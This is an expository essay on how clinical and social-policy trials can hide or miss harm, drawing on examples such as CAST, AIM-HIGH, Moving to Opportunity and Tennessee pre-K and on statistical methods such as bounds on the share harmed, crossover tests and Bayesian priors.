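The case for stopping a trial early is that participants should not bear risks for knowledge that won't help them. In the CONSENSUS-II trial, doctors gave enalapril or a placebo to 6,090 patients who had just had a heart attack. Six months later, 11.0% of the enalapril group and 10.2% of the placebo group had died. The difference was not significant, but it was enough to rule out a benefit. DeMets and colleagues report that doctors did not routinely give enalapril so soon after a heart attack and were unlikely to start if it didn't help. The trial's monitoring board therefore saw nothing for patients to gain from continuing, which might have harmed more of them.

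That argument is weaker when many people outside the trial are already taking the treatment. Stopping protects the participants, but other patients may continue to take it if their doctors hear only that the trial found no benefit. A treatment may also be worth taking for other reasons if it has no effect on the outcome being tested, but not if it makes that outcome worse. Milrinone, for example, improved heart function and helped people with heart failure to exercise, so some of them would reasonably have wanted it even if it did not prolong their lives. The board of the PROMISE trial therefore let it continue even after a survival benefit seemed unlikely. By the end, 168 of 561 patients on milrinone had died, compared with 127 of 527 on placebo.

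The board of the VEST trial faced a harder choice over vesnarinone, another drug for heart failure. A small earlier trial had suggested that a 60 mg dose cut deaths by more than half. When a benefit had become extremely unlikely, the results were still well short of the harm boundary, and the board continued the trial. It ended with 292 deaths among 1,275 patients on the 60 mg dose and 242 among 1,283 on placebo, a significant difference. Stopping for futility might have prevented some of the 50 extra deaths, but it would have left doctors with one very promising trial and one inconclusive trial of a drug that many patients were eager to take.

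Establishing harm in one trial can also protect people in another. A Finnish trial of beta-carotene supplements in about 29,000 male smokers ran to its planned end and found more lung cancers with the supplement (474 against 402). Many scientists were not convinced. An American trial, CARET, then found 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths. Those results did not meet CARET's own criteria for stopping, but its board considered them together with the Finnish results and decided to end treatment 21 months early.

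DeMets and colleagues conclude that ruling out a benefit may be enough for a new treatment, but that finding out whether a treatment is harmful becomes more important when it is in wide use. Niacin was in wide use, so by this reasoning it was important to learn whether it did harm. The AIM-HIGH board could stop its trial without abandoning that question because another trial, HPS2-THRIVE, had already enrolled its patients. When no other trial is under way, stopping for futility may leave the direction of the effect unknown indefinitely.

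### Harms that nobody measured

Researchers can't establish a harm they don't look for, and the Cochrane reviews that Howick and colleagues sampled gave some measure of harm for only 37% of interventions. Measuring the wrong harms can be as misleading as measuring none. In CAST, fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about as common with encainide or flecainide as with placebo, so a study that tracked only those problems would have made the drugs look safe. The pilot study for CAST had found that all three drugs later tested in the trial suppressed extra heartbeats, with no sign of major toxicity.

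Trials can also miss harms that occur before randomisation. All CAST patients took active drugs during the initial tryout, so the investigators had no comparison group for deaths in that period. When they continued the trial with moricizine alone, they gave some patients a placebo for the first two weeks. During those weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on placebo. The board had earlier let moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and the results slightly favoured it. Without the new comparison group, the board might have missed most of the harm.

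AIM-HIGH had a similar tryout period. A fifth of the 4,273 patients who began it never entered the trial proper, and the investigators randomised only people who could tolerate at least 1,500 mg of niacin a day. The trial's side-effect rates therefore probably understate the rates a new user should expect.

### Harms that nobody published

When the investigators announced the end of AIM-HIGH in 2011, Probstfield said that the trial had shown no significant side effects beyond the expected flushing and skin irritation. The main paper described adverse effects as rare. Three years later, the investigators published a fuller analysis in a letter to NEJM. Serious infections had occurred in 8.1% of patients on niacin, against 5.8% on placebo (P = 0.008), according to a summary on the journal's website (NEJM, 2014).

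This may not have been concealment, since nobody expected niacin to cause infections, and the letter appeared alongside the main results of HPS2-THRIVE, which had found the same problem. But for three years, a doctor who read everything published about AIM-HIGH would not have learned of a harm that affected about one in 43 patients treated.

Axford and colleagues list failure to publish among researchers' common responses to null or harmful results, and they cite several large reviews that found publication bias across a range of disciplines. They warn that a biased picture of what works can itself cause harm, and that statistical corrections for missing studies are imperfect.

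Publication bias can make a harmful programme look merely useless. Suppose 100 teams test a mentoring programme that raises reoffending from 40% to 45%, each with 500 people per group. About 36 teams will find significant harm. If those 36 leave their results unpublished and the other 64 publish, the published trials will all be null results, with an average estimated increase of 3.2 percentage points. A reviewer who counted significant results would find no harm. Pooling the 64 trials would still reveal harm, but would underestimate it by more than a third.

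### False alarms

Other practices exaggerate harm. If researchers test a harmless drug for 20 independent side effects, each at the usual two-sided 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly worse with the drug. Researchers often correct for multiple comparisons when they claim benefits but not when they report side effects, since they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger. Uncorrected tests are reasonable for choosing which side effects to investigate further, but unreliable for concluding that the drug causes them.

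Early counts can mislead too. When the CAST board met in September 1988, the figures showed 19 sudden deaths on the drugs and three on placebo. The board did not yet know which group was which, and it made no recommendation because there were so few events. The figures had crossed the advisory boundary for harm. But DeMets and Friedman report that if the clinics had sent in all their outstanding records by then, the count would have been 22 to 10, which was worrying but did not cross the boundary.

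The stroke count in AIM-HIGH was revised several times. The first count was 28 with niacin and 12 with placebo, a significant difference. After a review of the records, it was 27 to 15, counting only patients whose first event was a stroke. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that Boden called the signal "just a statistical anomaly, a play of chance." *Extended-release niacin therapy and risk of ischemic stroke*, the final analysis, counted all ischaemic strokes and found 32 with niacin and 18 with placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.78 (interval 1.00 to 3.17), and the P value was 0.050, or 0.063 after adjustment for other risk factors. The difference may be due to chance, but the data never justified Boden's confidence that it was.

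Occasionally, an early trend towards harm turns into a benefit. In ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after a heart attack, the board saw an early rise in deaths of about two standard errors but let the trial continue. Atenolol eventually reduced deaths by 15% among the trial's 16,000 patients. Doctors might never have discovered this benefit if the board had stopped the trial at the first significant sign of harm. DeMets and colleagues say that reversals this large are uncommon.

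## How an average effect of zero can hide harm

Even if a trial measures the right outcome, runs to its planned end and finds a negligible average effect, the programme may still have harmed many of the people in it. If mentoring stops one person from reoffending but causes another to reoffend, the reoffending rate doesn't change. Neither equivalence testing nor a bigger trial solves this problem, because the first only rules out large average effects and the second only measures the same average more precisely.

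### What two success rates can reveal

Suppose 40% of people reoffend with a mentor and 40% without one, in a trial so large that chance hardly matters. If not reoffending counts as success, the success rate is 60% in both groups. Each participant would either succeed in both situations, fail in both, succeed only with a mentor (helped), or succeed only without one (harmed). Researchers can't tell which, because they see each person's outcome in only one of the two situations.

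The two success rates still put limits on the share harmed. Let p0 be the success rate without the programme and p1 the rate with it. Everyone who is harmed would have succeeded without the programme, so the share harmed can't exceed p0. Everyone who is harmed also fails with the programme, so the share can't exceed 1 − p1 either. For the lower limit, people who succeed in both situations count equally towards both rates, so p0 − p1 is the share harmed minus the share helped. The share helped can't be negative, so the share harmed must be at least p0 − p1, and it can't be below zero. In short:

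max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

In the mentoring trial, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. At 40%, none of the mentored people who reoffended would have done so without a mentor, and mentoring prevented an equal number of others from reoffending.

The range is widest when both success rates are 50%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) introduces the problem with this example. All three columns below would produce the same trial results.

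| Out of every 100 people | Nobody affected | Outcomes with and without the programme unrelated | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Helped | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Fail either way | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The range is much narrower when the bad outcome is rare. In the CAST trial of heart drugs, about 3% of patients on placebo died, compared with about 8% of those on the drugs. Taking those rates at face value, the drugs killed between 5% and 8% of the patients who took them and saved at most 3%. If 1% of patients die in each arm of a trial, the treatment can't have killed more than 1% of the patients who took it. An average can therefore hide the most harm when success and failure are about equally common.

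### Narrowing the limits with data on individuals

Kallus shows how to tighten the limits using what researchers know about participants, such as age or employment history. Researchers calculate the limits separately for each type of person, then average them, weighting each type by how common it is. If half of the people in the mentoring trial were under 25, for example, the limits for that age group would get half the weight.

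| Group | Reoffend without a mentor | Reoffend with a mentor | Least share harmed | Greatest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 25 and over | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Everyone, ignoring age | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Everyone, using age | 40% | 40% | 5% | 25% |

The average effect is still zero, but the trial now shows that mentoring harmed at least 5% of participants. The upper limit also falls, because only 10% of the older people reoffended with a mentor, so mentoring can't have harmed more than 10% of them.

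The limits on the share harmed get closer as the known characteristics predict outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus with seven characteristics, the limits start at 0 and 50% and meet at 25% once the characteristics predict outcomes well enough. Real characteristics are rarely so informative. Kallus also re-analysed a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from public or private providers. On average, switching people from private to public counselling would slightly increase the share who found work within six months, so a government might make the switch, especially if it saved money. Without data on individuals, the lower limit on the share harmed by the switch was zero. With such data, it was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work within six months with private counselling but not with public.

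This method could easily exaggerate harm, because researchers who use the same people to find the groups that do worse and to measure how much worse they do will mistake some noise for harm. Kallus avoids this by finding the groups in one part of the data and measuring the effects in another. Even then, the method can only identify groups that did worse on average, not the individuals who were harmed.

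### Different sizes and opposite signs

Effects often differ in size between groups without changing direction. If mentoring cut reoffending by 8 percentage points among older people and 2 points among younger ones, a service might give older people priority, but both groups would benefit. In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for whether a treatment helps some groups and harms others. They called this a qualitative or crossover interaction, and noted that it usually matters more to doctors than a difference in size, presumably because different patients then need different treatments.

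The null hypothesis of the Gail-Simon test is that no two groups have true effects in opposite directions. Researchers divide each group's estimate by its standard error and square the result. They add up the squares for the groups that seem to benefit, do the same for the groups that seem to be harmed, and compare the smaller total with a critical value. Held's *gailSimon* provides software for the test that needs only an estimate and a standard error for each group.

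With two groups, the test finds opposite effects at the 5% level only if one estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.645 below. The test is stricter with more groups; if only one group in ten seems to be harmed, its estimate has to be at least about 3.3 standard errors from zero. Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, propose an alternative that has more power in some situations. But any such test needs good evidence of both a benefit and a harm, so trials large enough to detect an average effect will often be too small to show that some groups benefit while others are harmed.

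### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 low-income families who lived in public housing in very poor parts of five cities, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group received counselling and a housing voucher that for the first year was valid only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. The second received an ordinary voucher, and the third received none. Early evaluations of this experiment, called Moving to Opportunity, found no effect on the earnings of adults or older children.

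Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. For all children together, the offer of a restricted voucher raised earnings by an estimated $302 a year, with an interval from about −$830 to +$1,440. This was a null result, and the estimate was fairly small compared with the control group's average earnings of $13,807. But the estimated effects differed greatly depending on how old the children were when their families entered the experiment.

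| Effect of being offered the restricted voucher | Under 13 (95% interval) | Aged 13 to 18 (95% interval) | P value for opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings per year | +$1,624 (+$326 to +$2,922) | −$967 (−$2,641 to +$707) | 0.13 |
| Household income per year | +$2,231 (+$719 to +$3,743) | −$1,520 (−$3,680 to +$641) | 0.08 |
| College attendance at 18 to 20, in percentage points | +2.5 (+0.3 to +4.7) | −4.3 (−7.6 to −0.9) | 0.01 |

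The last column shows the results of Gail and Simon's test on the published estimates. The evidence of opposite effects is fairly strong for college attendance. The effect on earnings was significantly better for younger children than for older ones (P is about 0.02), but the older children's estimated loss could be due to chance.

Fewer than half of the families offered this voucher used it, so the estimated effects on children who moved are more than twice as large as the effects of the offer. Younger children who moved earned $3,477 a year more as young adults, a 31% increase over the control group's average.

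The estimated benefit to earnings fell by $364 for each extra year of age and reached zero at about 13. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different neighbourhood disrupts a child's life, while the benefits of living there build up over time, so only children who move early benefit overall. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it randomised vouchers, not children's ages, and families with teenagers may differ in other ways from families with small children. The estimates for the two age groups don't depend on the explanation, because vouchers were offered at random within each group.

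### Searching for groups after the fact

After a null result, researchers are tempted to look for groups in which something happened, and they will usually find some. Suppose mentoring affects nobody and the estimated average effect is exactly zero. If researchers split the participants into equal halves by any characteristic and one half appears to gain, the other must appear to lose by the same amount. By chance alone, about 2% of such splits would pass Gail and Simon's test. Researchers who try 20 unrelated splits therefore have about a one in three chance of finding false evidence of opposite effects.

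This was a concern in Moving to Opportunity because other researchers had already divided the families by city, race and sex. Chetty and colleagues say they predicted the age pattern from an earlier study of more than five million families who had moved, rather than finding it by searching. They also got similar results with age cut-offs of 12 and 14.

As a further check, they ran 5,000 simulations that randomly reassigned families to the three groups, and looked at five outcomes in 12 subgroups each time. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced any subgroup with results as strong as the real ones for younger children. This is good evidence that the vouchers helped younger children, but it is little evidence about whether they harmed older ones, which the check was not designed to test. The evidence for harm is mainly the older children's lower college attendance, which had a P value of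 about 0.013 before any correction for the number of comparisons.

### Early gains and later losses in Tennessee

An effect can also change sign over time in the same people. Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten (pre-K) to four-year-olds from low-income families, in classes of up to 20 with a licensed teacher. In 2009 and 2010, 79 program sites had more applicants than places and allocated the places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants, including 1,852 who were offered a place and 1,138 who went on a waiting list.

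| When researchers tested the children | Effect of being offered a place, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| End of pre-K | Significant gains, largest in literacy |
| End of kindergarten, a year later | Most gains no longer significant |
| Third grade, at about 9 | Reading −0.06, maths −0.12, science −0.10 |
| Sixth grade, at about 12 | English −0.13, maths −0.18, science −0.13 |

The losses in third and sixth grade were all statistically significant except in third-grade reading. An evaluator who stopped after the first year would have called the programme a success, and one who stopped a year later would have reported that it made little difference.

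About a third of the children on the waiting list eventually got a place, and some of those offered one didn't take it. After adjusting for both, Durkin and colleagues estimate that attending pre-K lowered sixth-grade maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 37th.

The early and late results come from different tests, and only the 1,076 children whose parents had consented took the early ones. But those children also had lower scores than their control group in sixth grade, so the difference between samples alone doesn't explain the change of sign. Missing data doesn't explain it either. About one child in ten had no sixth-grade records, but filling in estimated scores for them made little difference to the test results.

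The trial compared the programme with whatever families arranged instead. Among children in the smaller sample who did not attend, 63% were cared for at home, and most of the others went to private childcare or Head Start, a federal preschool programme. The trial therefore shows that this programme did worse than that mix of alternatives, which is the kind of harm that matters to a family choosing between them.

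Nobody knows why the early gains turned into losses. Teachers may have concentrated on skills such as naming letters, which other children soon learned in kindergarten. That could explain why the gains disappeared, but not why the children fell behind. Durkin and colleagues also speculate that the strict control needed in a class of 20 four-year-olds might prevent children from learning to control themselves. This would fit the finding that 23% of the children offered places had broken a school rule by sixth grade, compared with 19% of those not offered one.

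Searching for affected groups did not help much. In third grade, the effect on reading differed between Hispanic and other children, even after correction for multiple tests. By sixth grade, no such difference was significant.

The results also may not apply to pre-K today. According to the news report *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, the early findings contributed to a 2016 state law meant to improve the programme. In Boston, a lottery study found no difference in third-grade test scores, although nearly all the children who lost the lottery attended another preschool.

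The sign of the effect could change again. Durkin and colleagues cite a study of siblings in which Head Start improved adult outcomes although its effect on test scores had faded, and a later study of more recent cohorts that found mostly negative effects. The Tennessee researchers continued to collect data through high school, but they turned their attention to the effects of the pandemic on schooling, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*.

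### When one outcome improves and another worsens

Gains and losses can also cancel across outcomes. This is easier to detect than cancellation across people, because researchers can measure each outcome in every participant. They miss it mainly when they combine outcomes into a single score. In AIM-HIGH, the extra strokes with niacin hardly affected the combined count of cardiovascular events, partly because the other events were slightly less common (255 with niacin, 259 with placebo). The extra strokes may have been due to chance, but anyone who saw only the combined count would have missed them.

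Even when researchers report each outcome separately, some results are hard to classify as good or bad. In Tennessee, 11.7% of the children offered pre-K were in special education by sixth grade, compared with 8.4% of those not offered it. Pre-K could have caused learning problems, or it could have given schools an extra year to notice problems that already existed, which might be a benefit.

In Moving to Opportunity, the trade-off could occur within one family. Earlier research found that moving improved mothers' mental and physical health and made families safer, while Chetty and colleagues found no effect on adults' earnings. By moving, a mother with an eight-year-old and a fifteen-year-old might therefore have improved her own health and the younger child's prospects but reduced the older child's chance of going to college.

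### When hidden harm should change a decision

Kallus argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" This is true, but it doesn't always give a policy-maker a reason to act differently. If nobody can tell in advance who mentoring will help and who it will harm, the probation service can only offer it to everyone or to no one, and the same number of people will reoffend either way.

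Some of the hidden harm may also be just luck. Suppose mentoring only changes which days people travel into town, and so who happens to run into old accomplices. Some people will reoffend who otherwise would not have, and Kallus's definition counts them as harmed. But mentoring has not changed anyone's chances of reoffending, so participants would have no reason to avoid it.

Hidden harm matters more when the service can identify who is at risk. In the example with two age groups, offering mentoring only to people aged 25 and over would cut overall reoffending from 40% to 35%. This policy could still be wrong for up to 20% of people, since some younger people might have benefited from a mentor and some older ones might have done better without one. But no other policy based on age would do better on average. Chetty and colleagues similarly recommend aiming housing vouchers at families with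 young children, which is practical because housing agencies can easily find out children's ages.

The share harmed also matters if losses count for more than gains, as they might for an official who thinks causing a crime is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose each person harmed counts as much as two people helped. A programme is then worthwhile only if it helps more than twice as many people as it harms, which means the average benefit must be larger than the share harmed. If the average effect is zero, any harm makes the programme a bad choice. If the average benefit is 5 percentage points, the programme is worthwhile only if it harms fewer than 5% of people, and the limits on that share will often be too wide to tell.

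An average effect of zero may depend on who took part, so even a policy-maker who cares only about the average should want to know how the effect differs between groups. In the mentoring example, the effects cancel only because half of the participants were under 25. If a service in another city adopted the programme in the belief that it was harmless, and three-quarters of its clients were under 25, reoffending there would rise by 5 percentage points.

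## How likely harm is after an inconclusive result

Most of the unsuccessful results in the US cancer and UK collections were inconclusive, so people often have to decide about a programme that might be harmful. A significance test doesn't give the probability of harm. To estimate that probability, researchers have to combine the study's result with evidence about how the effects of similar interventions vary. The estimate depends on whether "harm" means any harm or only harm large enough to matter.

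### Results that point the wrong way

A sign error occurs when an estimate is statistically significant but its direction is the opposite of the true effect's. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let d be the size of the true effect divided by the standard error, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Then:

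share of significant results with the wrong sign = Φ(−1.96 − d) / [Φ(−1.96 − d) + Φ(d − 1.96)]

The share of significant results that have the wrong sign is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction divided by the study's power, which is the chance of a significant result in either direction. If the true effect is half a standard error, the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is 0.7% and the power is 7.9%, so 8.8% of significant results have the wrong sign. If the true effect is a tenth of a standard error, the figures are 2.0% and 5.1%, and 38.5% of significant results have the wrong sign.

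Suppose mentoring raises reoffending from 40% to 45%, and researchers test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error is about 10 points, twice the true effect. About one significant result in 11 would wrongly show that mentoring reduces reoffending, and the apparent reduction would be at least 19 points, because nothing smaller would be significant. About a third of the non-significant results would also show a reduction. With 500 people in each group, fewer than one significant result in 1,000 would have the wrong sign, but about 9% of the non-significant ones still would.

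Gelman and Carlin developed the idea while examining a study of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (P = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, about 40% of significant results from such a study would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.1 points, 49% of non-significant results would have the wrong sign, so their direction would be almost uninformative.

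One-sided tests don't solve this problem. Owen considers a study with 6% power, in which 20% of significant results from an ordinary two-sided test have the wrong sign. If the true effect is a slight benefit and researchers test only for harm at the 5% level, they will wrongly find harm 2.6% of the time. (Owen's introduction mistakenly gives 26%.) A two-sided test, with its stricter threshold, would make the same mistake only 1.2% of the time. If researchers instead test only for benefit, in a field where half the programmes do slight good and half do equally slight harm, 23% of the "benefits" they find will really be harms, compared with 20% for two-sided tests.

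Owen proposes requiring stronger evidence to claim a direction than to claim that the effect is not zero. If researchers use the 5% level and want at most one significant result in 100 to lead to a wrong claim about direction, they would name the direction only when P is below 0.001. That error limit holds however low the power is, but in many studies researchers would report an effect without saying whether it was good or bad.

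Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent, arguing that it only excludes a true effect of exactly zero and then recalculates a familiar quantity, such as the false positive rate of a directional test. Gelman replies on the same page that such calculations rest on strong assumptions but are still worth making regularly. The arithmetic is correct whatever it is called, but it is hard to use in practice because it requires the true effect, which someone with an inconclusive result doesn't know.

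### Combining a study with a prior

Bayesian methods replace the single assumed effect with a prior, a distribution of how likely each possible effect was before the study. *The maimed Martian, credible intervals and bias against benefit* (Kault, 2017) illustrates this with a police investigation. A Martian who knows nothing about human heights estimates that an attacker was 200 cm tall, and is 95% confident that he was between 170 and 230 cm. The police know that 95% of local men are between 150 and 190 cm. They combine this with the Martian's estimate and conclude that the attacker was probably between 163 and 196 cm.

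The same calculation works for a programme. Suppose the true effects of maths programmes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations of pupils' scores and a spread (the distribution's own standard deviation) of 0.10, so most programmes help a little and some do harm. A trial of one programme then estimates an effect of zero. To update the prior distribution, researchers average its mean with the trial's estimate, weighting the mean by 1/spread² and the estimate by 1/standard error². The new spread is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the two weights.

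With a standard error of 0.10, the two weights are equal, so the updated mean is 0.025 and the spread is 0.071. The chance that the programme lowers scores is the share of this distribution below zero, or 36%. A trial with a standard error of 0.03 would need about 2,200 pupils in each group. It would move the mean to 0.004 and the spread to 0.029.

| Evidence | Any harm | Harm beyond 0.10 | Benefit beyond 0.10 |
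|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 31% | 7% | 31% |
| Estimate of 0, standard error 0.10 | 36% | 4% | 14% |
| Estimate of 0, standard error 0.03 | 44% | 0.015% | 0.04% |

A more precise null result makes it more likely that the programme does some harm, because the updated distribution is centred closer to zero, but it makes harm large enough to matter far less likely. After the larger trial, the education authority would know almost nothing about the sign of the effect but could be confident that the effect was too small to matter. The smaller trial reduces the chance of harm that matters only from 7% to 4%.

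Readers can easily confuse the probability of any harm with the probability of harm large enough to matter. In *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) gives an example of a precise null result with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.94 to 1.02) and puts the probability of harm at about 5%. If harm means any increase in risk, the interval alone implies about 16%, and a prior centred on no effect would raise that figure. If it means an increase of 25% or more, Tanboga's example of a harm that matters, the probability is practically zero.

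An inconclusive result is more worrying when the estimate is negative. The summer school trial estimated an effect of −0.08 with a standard error of 0.10. With the same prior, the summer school has a 58% chance of lowering scores, an 11% chance of lowering them by more than 0.10, and a 5% chance of raising them by more than 0.10.

### What thousands of trials show about direction

The prior for maths programmes was invented, but researchers can estimate one from past trials. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) did this in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, using the main efficacy results of 23,551 trials in Cochrane reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-statistic, which is the sum of the signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) and random noise with a variance of 1. Nobody can separate the two in a single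 trial, but across thousands of trials researchers can subtract the variance of the noise from the total variance.

Van Zwet and colleagues modelled the z-statistics as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero with different spreads. They subtracted 1 from each variance to get the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, then simulated a million trials from that distribution and counted how often the estimate and the true effect had the same sign.

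| P value | Share of trials | Chance that the estimate has the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 6% | 66% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 79% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 91% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 95% |
| All above 0.05 | 71% | 71% |
| All at or below 0.05 | 29% | 98% |

The median trial had 13% power to detect its true effect, but only 2% of significant results had the wrong sign. Sign errors become common only when power is below about 10%, and trials with so little power produce few significant results.

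A null result can still give evidence about whether an intervention helps or harms. In the vitamin A trial, deaths were 12% higher with the supplement (P was about 0.19). For a typical Cochrane trial with a P value between 0.1 and 0.5, there is a 79% chance that the true effect has the same direction as the estimate, which here would mean that vitamin A increased deaths.

This 79% includes harms too small to matter, because a tiny effect in a huge trial can produce a high signal-to-noise ratio. The estimates are also usually too large. In half of the trials with P values between 0.1 and 0.5, the estimate was at least 67% larger than the true effect. So if the estimate is a 12% rise in deaths, the true rise is probably smaller, and there may be no rise.

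### Which trials are similar enough?

Applying these figures to a new trial means treating it as a random draw from the same collection. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, expect many statisticians to object. A Bayesian may know much more about a particular drug than a broad average can reflect, and other statisticians may reject the comparison altogether. Van Zwet and colleagues suggest using the average as a benchmark, which can serve as a lower bound on the chance of success for someone with good reason to be optimistic about a treatment and an upper bound for someone with good reason to be pessimistic.

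Even within medicine, the estimated chance of a sign error depends on which trials are used. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses 178 late-stage trials that compared a treatment with a placebo, and puts the chance at about 3% for a barely significant result. The mixture for all Cochrane trials implies about 7%.

For questions about harm, the most important choice is where to centre the prior. The Cochrane data don't show which direction is good for patients, so van Zwet and colleagues centred theirs on zero, which treats harm and benefit as equally likely before the trial. This is reasonable when researchers compare a new treatment with an established one, since either may be better. It is less reasonable when they add a treatment to standard care, because they rarely run such a trial unless they expect the addition to help.

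Kault used only trials of that second kind, excluding new drugs and devices. Of 100 results drawn at random from Cochrane reviews, 52 were significantly beneficial and none significantly harmful. Of the 48 that were not significant, 29 leaned towards benefit, 16 leaned towards harm and three were exactly zero. Kault estimated a prior from 101 earlier results. It gives a treatment about a one in three chance of having no effect, and otherwise its possible effects are centred on a benefit. With this prior, the expected effect was beneficial for 99 of the 100 treatments, including at least 15 of the 16 whose estimates leaned towards harm.

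Kault's result comes partly from averaging ratios. Doubling the chance of a good outcome and halving it are opposite effects, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a benefit. The assumption that a third of treatments do exactly nothing also lowers the probability of harm, since some of those treatments may do slight harm. Still, where the prior is centred makes a large difference. If a result leans towards harm, the treatment is probably harmful under the prior used by van Zwet and colleagues, but may well not be under Kault's.

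*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a guide to the experiments that companies run on their websites and products, warns that a prior that is too optimistic can increase the overestimation it is meant to correct. Tanboga therefore recommends trying at least three priors: one centred on no effect, one on the hoped-for benefit and one on harm. The optimistic prior must leave at least a 15% chance of harm, and the pessimistic prior at least a 15% chance of benefit. If all three lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion depends mainly on the data.

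The next table does this for two of the education authority's trials. All three priors have a spread of 0.10, with the optimistic one centred on +0.10 and the pessimistic one on −0.10.

| Prior | Summer school: any harm | Summer school: harm beyond 0.10 | Chess club: any harm | Chess club: harm beyond 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 44% | 6% | 27% | 0.05% |
| Centred on zero | 71% | 20% | 41% | 0.2% |
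| Pessimistic | 90% | 44% | 56% | 0.5% |

All three priors support the conclusion that the chess club does no meaningful harm. For the summer school, the chance of such harm ranges from 6% to 44%, depending on what the authority believed beforehand. A single figure such as 11% would make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

### Missing results

A prior based on published trials will be wrong if those trials are unrepresentative. When null results go unpublished, true effects look larger than they are, and researchers will overestimate how often an estimate has the correct sign.

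Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, examined 326,060 results from abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. Significant results were between 7 and 25 times as likely to appear there as non-significant ones. They therefore used only results at least 2.1 standard errors from zero, and assumed that among those, size did not affect the chance of publication. From these they estimated what the full set of results, including the missing ones, would look like.

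Chen and colleagues' findings are reassuring about significant results. For a trial in which a programme to rid patients of resistant bacteria reduced infections by 30% (P = 0.03), they put the chance that the programme truly reduces infections at between 91% and 97.5%, even after allowing for publication bias. But their estimates of how many results to expect close to zero, where null results lie, are much less certain, because they had to extrapolate from significant results alone.

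The problem is smaller for the Cochrane trials that van Zwet and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues found that significant results from these trials were at most two to three times as likely to appear as non-significant ones, and could not rule out that both were equally likely to appear. But neither team's method can detect whether researchers withheld results because they showed harm, and even a very large collection of trials won't correct for that.

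### Rare, large harms

A normal prior also assigns almost no probability to extreme effects. If the prior has a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.10, only about one maths programme in 4,000 would lower scores by more than 0.30. Few fields have enough large trials to confirm such a figure.

Suppose instead that 2% of programmes have much more variable effects, with a mean of zero and a spread of 0.50, and that a trial with about 90 pupils in each group estimates an effect of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.15. The interval runs from −0.54 to +0.04, so the result is inconclusive.

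| Prior | Harm beyond 0.10 | Harm beyond 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | 0.1% |
| Normal, with 2% of programmes much more variable | 26% | 0.9% |

Including the unusual programmes hardly changes the chance of a harm beyond 0.10, but it makes a harm beyond 0.30 about nine times as likely. If they made up 5% of all programmes instead of 2%, the chance of a harm beyond 0.30 would be about 2%. The normal prior leads us to treat a very bad estimate as mostly noise, which is usually correct but wrong when the programme is one of the rare disasters.

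The mixture that van Zwet and colleagues fitted is better in this respect, because about 7% of its trials come from a wide distribution with a spread of 5.6 standard errors. Their data support including such extreme results. But they ignored the direction of effects, so we can't tell from their data how many of the extreme ones were harms. Trials also rarely test interventions that people already expect to be disastrous.

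## What wasted effort costs and what harmful effort costs

To decide whether to run a programme, the probation service needs to know what a success would be worth, how bad each kind of failure would be, and what else it could do with the money, as well as how likely the programme is to do harm. The usual way to combine these is to calculate an expected value, which is the average result the service would get if it took the same gamble many times.

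### One scheme, three outcomes

Suppose the service is considering a mentoring scheme and counts everything in units of £10,000. The scheme has a 30% chance of success, which would prevent crime worth 100 units, and it costs 5 units whatever happens. Then:

expected value = chance of success × benefit − chance of harm × loss − cost

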